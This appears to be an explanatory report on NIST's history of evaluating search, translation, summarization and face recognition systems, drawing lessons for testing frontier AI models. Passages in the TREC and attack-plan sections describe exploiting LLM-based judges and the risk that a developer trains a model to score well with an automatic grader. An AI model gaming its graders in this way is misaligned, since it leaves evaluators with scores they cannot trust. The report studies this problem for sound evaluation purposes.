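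An assessor compares each sentence with the first passage it cites to judge whether the passage supports it. Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Suppose an answer has four sentences, of which the first has full support, the second has partial support, the third cites an unrelated passage and the fourth cites nothing. The answer earns 1.5 points. Dividing by the three sentences with citations gives a precision of 0.5, and dividing by all four sentences gives a recall of about 0.38. These scores measure whether an answer is faithful to its sources, so an answer that repeats a source's error can still get full marks.

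The track's organizers came from the University of Waterloo, Microsoft and Zipf AI, while NIST trained and supplied the assessors. The assessors could not keep up, so they judged search results for only 22 of the 105 requests, and for only three submissions from each team.

### Should a language model do the judging?

A language model could judge all 105 requests without stopping. Microsoft has used such models alongside human judges for Bing since late 2022, and a team led by researchers at Waterloo built an open version of Bing's method, called UMBRELA. UMBRELA gives a model a request and a passage, and the model grades the passage from 0 to 3.

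The main evidence in favor comes from the 2024 RAG track. For *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) scored 77 runs from 19 teams twice, once with NIST's human judgments on 27 topics and once with UMBRELA's. The two rankings had a tau of 0.890 with scores based on the top 20 results and 0.944 with the top 100. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for ranking systems, and that having people check or filter its work brought no obvious gain.

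Agreement was much weaker on single topics and individual labels. On a single topic, the average tau for the top 20 results was only 0.553. *UMBRELA* (2024), by the tool's developers, had reported only "fair agreement" with human assessors on individual labels. The tool was also more lenient, giving the top grade to 384 passages that the assessor had put one grade lower, while the two agreed on the top grade for 263. The 0.890 happens to equal the figure for Voorhees's human assessors, but the collections and measures differ, and Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the money and time to have a second person judge the same topics.

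Soboroff was one of two NIST co-authors of that study. In his own paper from the same year, he argues against using models this way. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does a judge. Scoring the system against the judge's answer key measures how closely they agree, so no system can score higher than the key. If a model writes the key, a better system that finds relevant documents the model missed will lose points for them. Soboroff adds that if a model were the better judge of relevance, its owners would use it as the search engine.

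Soboroff accepts that human answer keys have the same ceiling. One 2024 topic was what the general Marius had changed in Rome. UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage that described Marius in riddles without naming him, but the human assessor marked it irrelevant. Soboroff replies that search engines exist to serve people, so human judgment is the right ideal. The earlier paper *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) makes a similar point, and its main concern is that language models are not people.

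The ceiling argument is weaker than it seems because an imperfect answer key can still rank systems correctly. Voorhees showed this with human assessors who disagreed about most of the documents. The ranking can go wrong when the judge and the systems make the same mistakes, which is most likely when both use the same model.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) shows how this could happen. In its reanalysis of the 2024 data, tau fell to 0.51 among the top 20 systems, where the human and automatic rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. The overall tau was high partly because any judge could spot the weak systems. To exploit an automatic judge, Clarke's team had also entered a run that ranked candidate passages by a language model's grades. It came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessors.

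Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The results improved by human judgment, so honest teams would have good reason to do it. But the automatic scores became much less informative. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA and between 0.68 and 0.72 under human assessors. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, so the automatic ranking was closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to a match.

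On this evidence, a model can sort good systems from bad ones cheaply, but it shouldn't be the final judge of which of the best is better. These results come from 2024 models. Newer ones surely make fewer mistakes, but the circularity remains because search teams can use them too. In 2025 the track's organizers used several language models together as a judge and again found close agreement on the overall ranking, but less on individual requests. They kept the human assessors as the reference. Soboroff would also let a model check for assessors' mistakes, or write the answer key if people had first trained it on judgments that the competing systems never saw.

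### Grading an attack plan

NIST's search group had therefore worked for decades on how to score an output when competent people disagree about it, a problem that testers of frontier models met again in 2023. Voorhees's experiment applies to these tests almost unchanged. If experts are grading a model's plans for breaking into a network, NIST can have two more experts grade a sample, swap their grades in and see whether the conclusion changes. The nuggets resemble the rubric such a test needs. Clarke and Dietz's warning also holds, since a developer could train a model specifically to score well with an automatic grader.

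TREC's reassuring results are about rankings, however, and a dangerous-capability evaluation often has to compare a score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model's attack plans score 60%, and a strict grader gives them 45% while a lenient one gives them 70%. Both graders may agree that this model is more capable than the last one, but the developer still won't know whether to add the safeguards.

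NIST would also have had to find different assessors. TREC has relied on people such as retired intelligence analysts, who can choose topics that interest them and judge whether a passage answers a question, but judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes a biologist. NIST already knew how to train assessors and check their consistency.

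## Scoring machine translations and summaries

Four professional translators given the same news article will produce four different texts, and all four may be good. NIST scored speech recognition by counting every departure from a single transcript as an error, so it couldn't score translations the same way. It regularly tested machine translation and automatic summarization from 2001, and these tests were its closest experience before 2023 with text that has no single right answer.

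At first only people could do the scoring, which was slow and expensive. In July 2001 IBM presented an automatic method called BLEU at a meeting of TIDES, a DARPA language program. IBM showed that BLEU scores closely followed human ratings, and DARPA commissioned NIST to build a scoring tool based on the method (Doddington, 2002, *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*).

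### How BLEU works

BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations, called references. For each length from one word to four, it calculates precision, the share of the machine's n-grams (sequences of n words) that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it occurs in any one reference, so a system can't raise its precision by using "the" more often than the references do.

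Precision alone would reward a system for translating only the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore has a brevity penalty (BP), which lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 to p4 are the four precisions. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

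*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which the single reference translation is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times" and the machine's version is "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
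|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 11 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 3 words | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 4 words | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |

The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.35. The output has 12 words and the reference has 13, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 13/12), or 0.92. The BLEU score is the product of the mean and the penalty, 0.32.

That is a harsh score for a fluent sentence that lost only the word "American". The machine put "this week" in a different place and wrote "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia", and each of these harmless changes broke several longer word sequences. In real tests, NIST added up the matches over a whole set of documents and usually had four reference translations, so a good paraphrase had more chances to match. But BLEU was still a substitute for human judgment, and someone had to check how well the two agreed.

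### Checking BLEU against human ratings

The human raters in these tests scored each translation for fluency, which is how good the English is, and adequacy, which is how much of a reference translation's meaning it conveys. They judged fluency without seeing the reference. Doddington compared both ratings with BLEU scores for systems that translated French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese into English. The correlation across systems was above 0.9 in every case except the fluency of the Japanese-to-English systems, which were all of similar quality.

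The correlation was much lower among professional translators. Their BLEU scores were clearly higher than the machines', but BLEU was poor at ranking them against each other, perhaps because the differences between them were subtle. So in 2002 NIST already had evidence that a metric that worked on weak systems might not work on strong ones.

Doddington also found that changing the text could matter more than changing the scorer. For six Chinese systems, an automatic score predicted human adequacy ratings on the same news source better than human ratings on one source predicted human ratings on another. The score was NIST's own variant of BLEU, which gives more weight to rare word sequences, partly to make it harder to game.

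NIST kept human raters in the evaluations while it learned how far it could trust the metric. In its evaluation plan, NIST (2002) allowed for later rounds with only automatic scoring "if that proves adequate". Four years later BLEU was the official metric, but NIST (2006) still planned to have people rate up to six of the systems.

In the 2005 round of NIST's open evaluations, twenty teams translated 100 news articles from Arabic, 100 from Chinese, or both. NIST chose articles published from December 1, 2004, and let teams train only on data that existed before that date, so no system could have trained on the test articles. NIST (2005) reported a BLEU score of 0.51 for Google's main Arabic entry and 0.11 for one from Systran, an established translation company. Google scored 0.35 on Chinese, which can't be compared directly with its Arabic score because the articles and reference translations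 were different.

NIST warned readers not to treat the round as a product test or as a sign of how well the systems would do in actual use. Teams had sent in only their translations, and NIST had not examined the systems.

### The entry that readers preferred

One of the 2005 Arabic entries came sixth by BLEU and first by human ratings. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, used this result to argue that the field relied too heavily on BLEU. Among the seven entries that people had rated, BLEU scores explained 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings, which rose to 87% when this entry was excluded.

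The entry came from a company called Linear B, and Callison-Burch had written its system description. It was not fully automatic, because English speakers who knew no Arabic chose among the machine's alternative phrases and edited the result. NIST had already marked the entry as not directly comparable with the others, so a reader could dismiss it as an exception. The other six were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same translated texts, and most of their developers had used BLEU to tune the settings, so it is not surprising that BLEU ranked them well.

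Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran a second test, with fully automatic systems. They compared Systran's translator, which used hand-written rules, with two statistical systems they had built. They trained the weaker one on only 1/64 of the available data, and its BLEU score was still slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 translated sentences from each system, and the ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran.

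One weakness of BLEU is that it hardly restricts word order. A translation can be divided wherever a two-word sequence matches no reference, and the resulting phrases can go in any order without lowering the score. One sentence from the 2005 test, about a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami, divides into eight such phrases, which can be arranged in 40,320 (8!) ways. All of these score at least as well as the original, and nearly all are gibberish.

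Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. This seems right, and it matters for any automatic grader of frontier models. A grader whose scores match experts' scores on last year's models may have been checked on only one kind of output, so its scores may not match on models that work differently.

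### Counting an editor's changes

By then DARPA was moving to a different measure, human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), for its next translation program, GALE. The program ran from 2006 to 2011, with NIST as the evaluator. To compute HTER, an editor who is a native English speaker corrects the machine's output until it is understandable and means the same as a reference translation. The score is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the reference, so lower is better. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase of any length.

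*Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006) describes NIST's preparations. In its worked example, the second half of the machine's sentence reads "on October 6 on a a comprehensive blockade against Palestine", which the editor changed to "the Israeli military began a comprehensive blockade against Palestine on October 6". That took seven edits: four insertions (a comma and "the Israeli military"), one substitution, one deletion and one move. The reference had 20 words, so the score is 7/20, or 35%.

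In the sentence about Saudi Arabia, a program that compares the output directly with the reference counts four edits, for an edit rate of 4/13, or 31%. A human editor would probably accept "the Saudis" and the position of "this week" and insert only "American", which would lower the rate to 1/13, or 8%.

In NIST's first trial of the method, four of its scientists and a high-school English teacher each edited three systems' translations of ten Arabic news articles. Their totals ranged from 584 to 649 edits for the best system and from 962 to 1,178 for the worst. Bad translations can be repaired in many ways, and some editors found repairs that took fewer edits. In a second trial, with Chinese articles, the edit rate's correlation with careful adequacy ratings averaged 0.83, compared with 0.76 for BLEU. Each correlation covered only ten documents, and Przybocki and colleagues claimed only a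 suggestion of significance.

Snover and colleagues had tested the method on single sentences, where every measure does worse. HTER correlated with the average human rating at 0.63, and BLEU at 0.39. The two human judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.48. But the translations came from one good system and one poor one, which tends to inflate correlations, and the editors had been coached to keep HTER low.

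Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, repeated the experiment with nine language pairs, output from 131 systems, uncoached editors and at least 15 ratings for each translation. HTER's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.78. They also calculated BLEU against the edited texts, and it did as well as HTER for seven language pairs and significantly better for two. For German to English, using the edited text instead of an ordinary reference raised BLEU's correlation from 0.43 to 0.85. The human editing mattered much more than the formula for counting the differences.

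Editors in Snover's study took three to seven minutes a sentence, so a test of 1,000 sentences would need 50 to 117 hours of editing for each system. Reference translations were also expensive. LDC, the consortium that supplied much of NIST's language data, put the cost of translation at about 25 cents a word, so four references for a 100,000-word test would cost around $100,000. Each batch took six to eight weeks.

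DARPA paid for this because it wanted to know whether a translation was good enough to use, which BLEU could not show. Earlier studies had found the edit rate at which military personnel could use a translation directly, and GALE used this to set a pass mark. According to Language Log's *HTER* (2008), one phase required 90% of the material to need at most 20 edits per 100 words for Arabic news and 25 for Chinese. The Chinese results fell short despite the easier target.

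So NIST had run tests with a threshold that was tied to a use and had consequences for the developers. NIST's search group never got that experience from TREC.

### Testing the scoring methods themselves

By 2008 NIST's translation staff were openly dissatisfied with how they measured translation quality. NIST's *MetricsMATR* (2008) reports that nobody had shown that automatic metrics could consistently predict whether a translation would be useful. Human ratings were slow, subjective and hard to standardize, and they no longer applied once a team updated its system. Developers were also tuning their systems to the metrics, so flaws that the metrics missed went uncorrected.

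NIST responded with a contest between metrics. In the 2008 round, it ran 39 metrics, including seven existing ones for comparison, on translations it kept secret, and compared their scores with several kinds of human judgment. It held a second round in 2010 with the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), an academic series. *MetricsMaTr10 Evaluation Overview & Summary of Results* (Peterson, Przybocki and colleagues, 2010) ranked 23 metrics by how closely their scores followed adequacy ratings. BLEU came between 10th and 12th, depending on whether sentences, documents or systems were compared. A version of METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word, came first in all three comparisons.

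Human judges rated adequacy from 1 to 7, and for any score above 4 they also had to say whether the translation meant essentially the same as the reference. They said no for slightly more than half of the translations they scored 5 and for 31% of those they scored 6. A set of translations with a high average rating can therefore include many that don't mean the same as the reference, so anyone who sets a pass mark on a seven-point scale should first ask the yes-or-no question.

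The choice of metric could also change a system's ranking. NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) lists 12 Chinese-to-English systems trained under the same data limits. On one set of documents, the University of Southern California's entry came second by METEOR, fifth by BLEU and eleventh by edit rate. NIST printed the scores side by side, listed the teams alphabetically and declined to call any single metric a complete indicator of performance.

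For frontier testing, this is probably the most useful work NIST's translation group did. A body that uses a program to grade thousands of answers about chemistry or hacking has to find out where the program's grades differ from an expert's. NIST's staff had designed that kind of study, collected about 54,000 human judgments for it and published results that reflected poorly on the metric they used themselves.

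### Summaries

Summaries are harder to score than translations, because people also disagree about what belongs in one. In 2001 NIST began the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly shared task in summarization. In 2008 the task moved to a new NIST series, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). In a typical round, each system summarized a set of news articles within a length limit, and several people wrote their own summaries of the same articles.

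Lin and Hovy, in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, found that BLEU, the translation metric, did not always give good results on summaries, but that counting shared single words matched human ratings surprisingly well. Chin-Yew Lin developed this idea into ROUGE, which became the standard automatic score for summaries. BLEU measures how much of the machine's text appears in the reference, while the basic form of ROUGE measures recall, or how much of the human summary appears in the machine's. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs.

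Suppose a person writes "The dam failed after heavy rain and flooded two villages", and a system writes "Heavy rain flooded two villages". The system's sentence has five of the person's ten words, so ROUGE-1 is 50%, and three of the nine pairs of adjacent words, so ROUGE-2 is 33%. Another system writes "The dam flooded after heavy rain and failed two villages". That is nonsense, but it scores 100% on ROUGE-1 and 56% on ROUGE-2.

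The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau of Columbia University introduced in 2004, scores summaries by their meaning instead of their words. Annotators mark the facts, called summary content units, in several human summaries. Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. The original score is the total weight of the units in a system's summary, divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units.

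Suppose all four human summaries mention that the dam failed, three mention the flooded villages, two mention the rain and one mentions that a minister resigned. A system that reports the villages and the resignation gets 3 + 1 = 4. The best possible pair of facts would get 4 + 3 = 7, so the system's score is 4/7, or 0.57. TREC's nuggets work similarly, but someone decides which facts are vital, whereas a pyramid weights each fact by how many human writers independently included it.

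NIST's assessors also read each summary and rated how well it met the stated need for information, usually on a scale of 1 to 5. This rating, called responsiveness, required no reference summary and became the standard for judging the other scores. Among automatic systems, ROUGE and pyramid scores generally produced rankings close to the assessors', and pyramid scores tended to be closer. ROUGE was less reliable for comparing machines with people. The assessors rated human summaries far above those from the best systems, but the gap in ROUGE scores was much smaller.

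Soricut and Brill (2004), in *A Unified Framework for Automatic Evaluation using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, found that the word-matching formula that best explained human ratings depended on the task (translation, summarization or question answering) and even on the guidelines the raters had followed. A tester who borrows an automatic grader from another task therefore has to validate it again.

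### What is still in use

NIST's open translation evaluations ended in 2015, and NIST now lists them among its past projects, along with GALE and the metric contests. NIST's *Projects/Programs* lists the Text Analysis Conference as ongoing, but the conference's main news summarization tasks ended in the early 2010s. From 2018 to 2021, NIST evaluated MATERIAL, a program in which systems searched foreign-language documents and wrote short English summaries so that an analyst could see which were relevant. NIST's later tests of generative models included summarization again.

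WMT, NIST's partner in 2010, took over as the main public test of translation and still runs every year. By 2025 its human raters were marking the errors in each translation and scoring it directly, a method that has largely replaced post-editing for ranking systems. Neural metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings, have replaced BLEU as the preferred automatic method. They can recognize a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference translation.

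Research papers in 2026 still use BLEU and ROUGE, mainly because they are inexpensive to run, repeatable and comparable with older results. For summaries, researchers increasingly also use a language model as a judge. Few people now build full pyramids by hand, but TREC's 2025 track for answers with citations still uses the method of breaking a text into small facts and checking each one.

### Average quality and the best attempt

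All of these tests measured how good a system's output was on a fixed task, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to measure the most that a model could do when pushed. GALE's pass mark required 90% of the material to be good enough, so a translator that was excellent on 5% of documents and useless on the rest would have failed badly. But a model that writes a working attack 5% of the time may be very dangerous if the attacker can retry.

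Averages over a test set are the wrong summary for that purpose, but NIST's statisticians could easily have changed the summary. Producing the best attempt is harder, and NIST had always left that to the teams, here as in the speech tests.

Scoring against references is also a problem because it assumes that a person has already written a good answer and that other good answers will resemble it. An attack plan can match an expert's almost word for word and still fail because of one wrong command, much like the summary in which the dam and the villages change places. A plan that uses a method no expert thought of might work and still score badly, as the Linear B translations did. Running the attack in a sandbox avoids both errors, but NIST's language testers had no equivalent.

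They came closer with tests of what a reader could do with a translation. Peterson and colleagues describe one in which people read machine output and tried to answer questions written from the original text. Adding a comparison group without the translation would turn this into a small uplift study. A tester from that program would have understood the design of such a study, but would not have known how to recruit novices for laboratory work or keep them safe.

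NIST still had much of this knowledge when the government turned to it in 2023, although its last open translation round had been eight years earlier. Mark Przybocki, the testing division's chief in 2020, had worked on the translation tests and run the metric contests. The methods had mostly come from elsewhere: BLEU from IBM, edit rate from the University of Maryland and the company BBN, ROUGE from the University of Southern California, and the Pyramid method from Columbia. NIST contributed by finding out where they failed. It could have done the same for the automatic graders of frontier models without hiring from an AI company, if somebody else had supplied the experts and elicited the models' best performance.

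## The Face Recognition Vendor Test

The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) is NIST's long-running evaluation of face recognition software. NIST runs the software itself on photographs the developers have never seen, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. In its speech, search and translation tests, NIST mostly scored output that the teams had produced on their own computers.

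### From FERET to monthly results

The tests grew out of FERET, a Defense Department face recognition program that began in 1993. By 1996 its researchers had collected 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people. P. Jonathon Phillips, who later ran NIST's face tests, worked on the program from the start. Jackson's *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* reports that the one algorithm in the 1993 test rejected 79 of every 100 genuine matches when set to let through one impostor in 1,000. By 1997 the number of genuine matches rejected had fallen to 54 in 100.

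The first evaluation under the FRVT name took place in 2000. A much larger one followed in 2002, under a mandate in the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. According to Route Fifty's *Who is It?*, 14 vendors' systems had to compare 121,000 photographs of Mexican visa applicants with one another, about 15 billion comparisons in all. The systems also had to run for two weeks without breaking down. NIST had 16 sponsors for the test, including law enforcement and defense agencies and government bodies from Australia, Canada and Britain.

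In 2005 NIST gave developers a large set of practice images and challenged them to cut errors tenfold. The next year it tested their algorithms on 50,000 images the developers had not seen. The average rejection rate in 2002 had been 20 in 100, and in 2006 four algorithms had rates of 2 in 100 or lower. Some of that improvement probably came from better images, since the 2006 set included high-resolution stills.

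Before 2017, developers had to wait years for the next round of testing. Since then, NIST has tested algorithms as developers submit them and updated its results about once a month. NIST split the program in two in August 2023, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and security technology. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that establishes who someone is. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyzes pictures in other ways, such as estimating a person's age or detecting whether a passport photo blends two people's faces.

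### How NIST runs the software

A developer submits its algorithm as a compiled library, a file of machine code that NIST can run without seeing how it works. The library must fit an interface that NIST specifies. It turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the person's identity, and then compares templates. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) explains that entry is free and open worldwide, but developers pay for the programming.

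NIST runs all the libraries on its own machines under the same limits. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a recent test on video in which a library had one second on a single processor core to search 10,000 people, and NIST rejected any code that crashed.

NIST sequesters its main test photographs, which come from government work such as police bookings, visa applications and border crossings. The ground truth is the identity that an agency recorded with each photograph. Clerks sometimes record the wrong identity, and by 2018 the best algorithms were accurate enough for these errors to noticeably distort their measured miss rates. When NIST corrected for the errors, one algorithm's miss rate in a search of 12 million people fell from 0.45% to 0.27%.

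Anyone could enter the large searches until October 2026, when NIST began requiring new entrants to first reach a minimum accuracy on one-to-one comparisons (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

### Thresholds and large galleries

As in the speaker tests, the software scores each comparison, and a pair counts as a match if its score reaches the threshold the system's operator has set. NIST calls the false alarm rate here the false match rate, or the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. It calls the miss rate the false non-match rate, or the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below the threshold.

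These rates describe verification, in which the system compares a traveler, say, with one passport photo. In identification, the system searches for a face in a gallery of many people, and the number of chances for a false match grows with the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not in a gallery of N people produces at least one false match is

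1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

A false match rate of one in a million would be excellent for a passport gate, but at that rate a search of a gallery of 12 million people would produce 12 false matches on average. To keep false alarms to one search in 1,000, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. Some developers' algorithms adjust for the size of the gallery so that false matches don't increase with it. With the others, the operator has to raise the threshold, and the system then misses more of the people who are in the gallery.

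The 2018 results for one of Microsoft's algorithms show how much more. Suppose an agency with a gallery of 12 million makes 10,000 searches for people who are in it and 10,000 for people who are not:

| | No threshold | Threshold set for one false alarm per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery whom the search misses | 45 | 1,580 |
| People not in the gallery for whom the search returns a candidate | 10,000 | 10 |

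Without a threshold, a miss means that the right person was not the top candidate. Searching this way suits a detective with one photograph and time to look through the candidates. A licensing office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day for duplicate identities needs a threshold, because otherwise its staff would have to review every search. The same algorithm has a miss rate of 0.45% without a threshold and 15.8% with one, so the relevant rate depends on the use.

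### The 2018 identification study

Those figures come from a study of 127 algorithms, nearly all from companies. Grother and colleagues called it the largest public and independent evaluation of face recognition ever conducted. The main data set had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. Smaller sets contained webcam pictures, news and amateur photographs, and faces from surveillance-style video.

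NIST also repeated its 2013 test exactly, searching a gallery of 1.6 million. The best algorithm in 2013 had failed to put the right person first in 4.1% of searches, and the best in 2018 failed in 0.23%. In its press release, *NIST Evaluation Shows Advance in Face Recognition Software's Capabilities*, NIST described the software as 20 times better. But with a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 searches, the miss rate fell only from 9.7% to 1.6%, a factor of six.

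The best algorithms were much better than the rest. At least 28 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from 2013, but the least accurate algorithms had error rates above 50% in some scenarios. A buyer who had read only that face recognition was now nearly perfect could have bought an inaccurate algorithm.

Grother and colleagues attributed the progress to convolutional neural networks, which had almost completely replaced the older methods. Researchers elsewhere had developed those networks, mostly for other kinds of images. As in speech recognition, NIST measured a breakthrough it had not made, though Grother and colleagues believe that regular public tests helped the field improve.

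### The 2019 demographic study

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested whether face recognition algorithms worked equally well for everyone. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Much of the public debate at the time was based on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from recognizing someone.

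False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On high-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data mattered. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

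NIST reported false match and false non-match rates for each group at a fixed threshold, because giving each group its own threshold can hide large differences. Suppose a building's entry system has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. A researcher could set a separate threshold for each group so that both have a rate of 1 in 100,000, and then report only the false non-match rates. Grother and colleagues found that most academic studies did something like this. But a real system nearly always has one threshold for everybody, so an impostor from the second group would be a hundred times as likely to get in as one from the first.

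A false match in a gallery search can lead to a false accusation. NIST tested these searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher rates of false positives for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). But for a few algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, NIST detected no difference in false positives between groups. The fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate.

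NIST described the study's limits in detail. Only the mugshots had a record of race, so for the other photographs NIST used country of birth, restricted to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. The study did not investigate why the differences arose, and it left out the people who review a system's candidates, who also make mistakes. It did not judge how large a difference was acceptable. Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had formally specified this for any biometric application.

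### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition algorithms now make so few errors on good photographs that there is little left to measure. In March 2025, the 11th-place algorithm put the right person first in 99.93% of searches comparing webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Algorithms also miss few matches at strict thresholds. One from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% at one false alarm per 1,000 searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The best miss rate at that setting in 2018 was 1.6%, even though the gallery was smaller.

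Progress has been uneven since. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) used NIST's leaderboard to show that accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed in three years, while errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. Those errors are still falling for some vendors. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported over 40% fewer errors on that task than its 2025 entry. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between leading vendors had narrowed by August 2026, and that vendors were competing on harder conditions such as faces in profile.

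Video is one of those harder conditions. Hom and colleagues compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same recordings. The miss rate fell from 35% to 5% in a passenger concourse and from 62% to 20% on television footage of celebrities, who often face away from the camera. Recognition was possible at 300 meters, even through air turbulence, but became much less accurate at 650 meters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* similarly reports about one error per 1,000 attempts in controlled settings, but much lower accuracy on surveillance images, where accuracy is also harder to measure.

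### What people did with the results

NIST designed the tests to help federal and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use face recognition. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell this technology, says in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that important federal programs use the most accurate algorithms. It also argues that the "undetectable" demographic differences in the best algorithms cast doubt on claims of inherent bias. This is a fair reply to the claim that all face recognition must be biased, but it is less reassuring about the majority of algorithms, for which NIST did find differences.

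A Virginia law that took effect in 2022 requires face recognition used by police to have scored at least 98% true positives in a NIST evaluation, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The law sets no maximum false positive rate, so the 98% is hard to interpret. In a search of 12 million people, Microsoft's 2018 algorithm would have passed easily with no threshold but failed badly with the strict one. NIST had published both results, but it could not control which one a legislature would use.

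Vendors mostly used the results in advertising. NIST states in its reports that naming a product is not an endorsement, but a high rank from a neutral government laboratory is valuable to a company. Keyless, which ranked 11th in March 2025, publicized its result. Because there are many categories, several companies can claim to lead at once.

Because developers want to rank well, NIST also has some influence over what they work on. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that developers entered mainly to reduce their overall false negatives, and that NIST planned to report results in a way that would push them to equalize false positives across groups. By August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security was advertising top-tier fairness on that measure. Other vendors have been slower, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported the following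 month that disparities between groups persisted in the one-to-one results.

### Does this success carry over to language models?

The face tests are probably the best evidence that NIST can test commercial AI systems at scale. One critic argued in late 2023 that they provide little evidence about whether it can test language models. There is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person, but not to how persuasive a model is or how much its knowledge would help someone do harm. The government also had an unusual advantage in testing face recognition because it had collected millions of labeled photographs, and it has nothing comparable in text. The critic suspected that the test's technical quality was unremarkable compared with public benchmarks, and that its main value might be that developers could not easily cheat. The critic also had doubts about NIST's earlier handwriting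 data, and preferred that the government pay universities and companies to build benchmarks, for example through prizes.

The objection that frontier AI tests lack definite answers is correct for persuasion, but weaker for abilities such as hacking, where a program can often check the result. For answers that need judgment, NIST could turn to its search and translation testers. Testing face recognition was also less simple than it looks, because the testers had to work out which errors mattered to which users, and whether groups combined in one average differed a hundredfold. Anyone scoring "hacking ability" would face similar questions.

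Police, consular and border officers took the photographs used in the test, and their agencies let NIST use them. A dangerous-capability evaluation would need knowledge of weapons and of real computer break-ins, much of which other parts of the government hold. Because NIST is a federal laboratory with a record of keeping other agencies' data secret, it is in a better position to ask for that knowledge than a university or a start-up. But it would still need people who could turn the knowledge into tasks.

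The suspicion about technical quality seems mostly wrong. Grother and colleagues compared their test with two public benchmarks. Labeled Faces in the Wild tested one-to-one matching at very high false match rates, which was easy. MegaFace mainly counted how often the right person ranked first, so it did not measure whether a system could search a huge gallery with few false alarms. NIST measured that because its sponsors needed to know.

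Frontier testing also needs secret tasks and a neutral tester, so there would be reason to want NIST's help even if the critic were right that the main value lay in preventing cheating. NIST's 2026 program for vision-language models applies the same idea.

Test tasks are harder to keep secret with a frontier model, though. A face recognition company gives NIST a small file that runs on an ordinary processor. Frontier developers usually keep their models on their own computers, so the tester has to send the developer the tasks and rely on an agreement about what it may store. NIST could closely follow its face recognition procedure only for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and even then it would need far more computing power.

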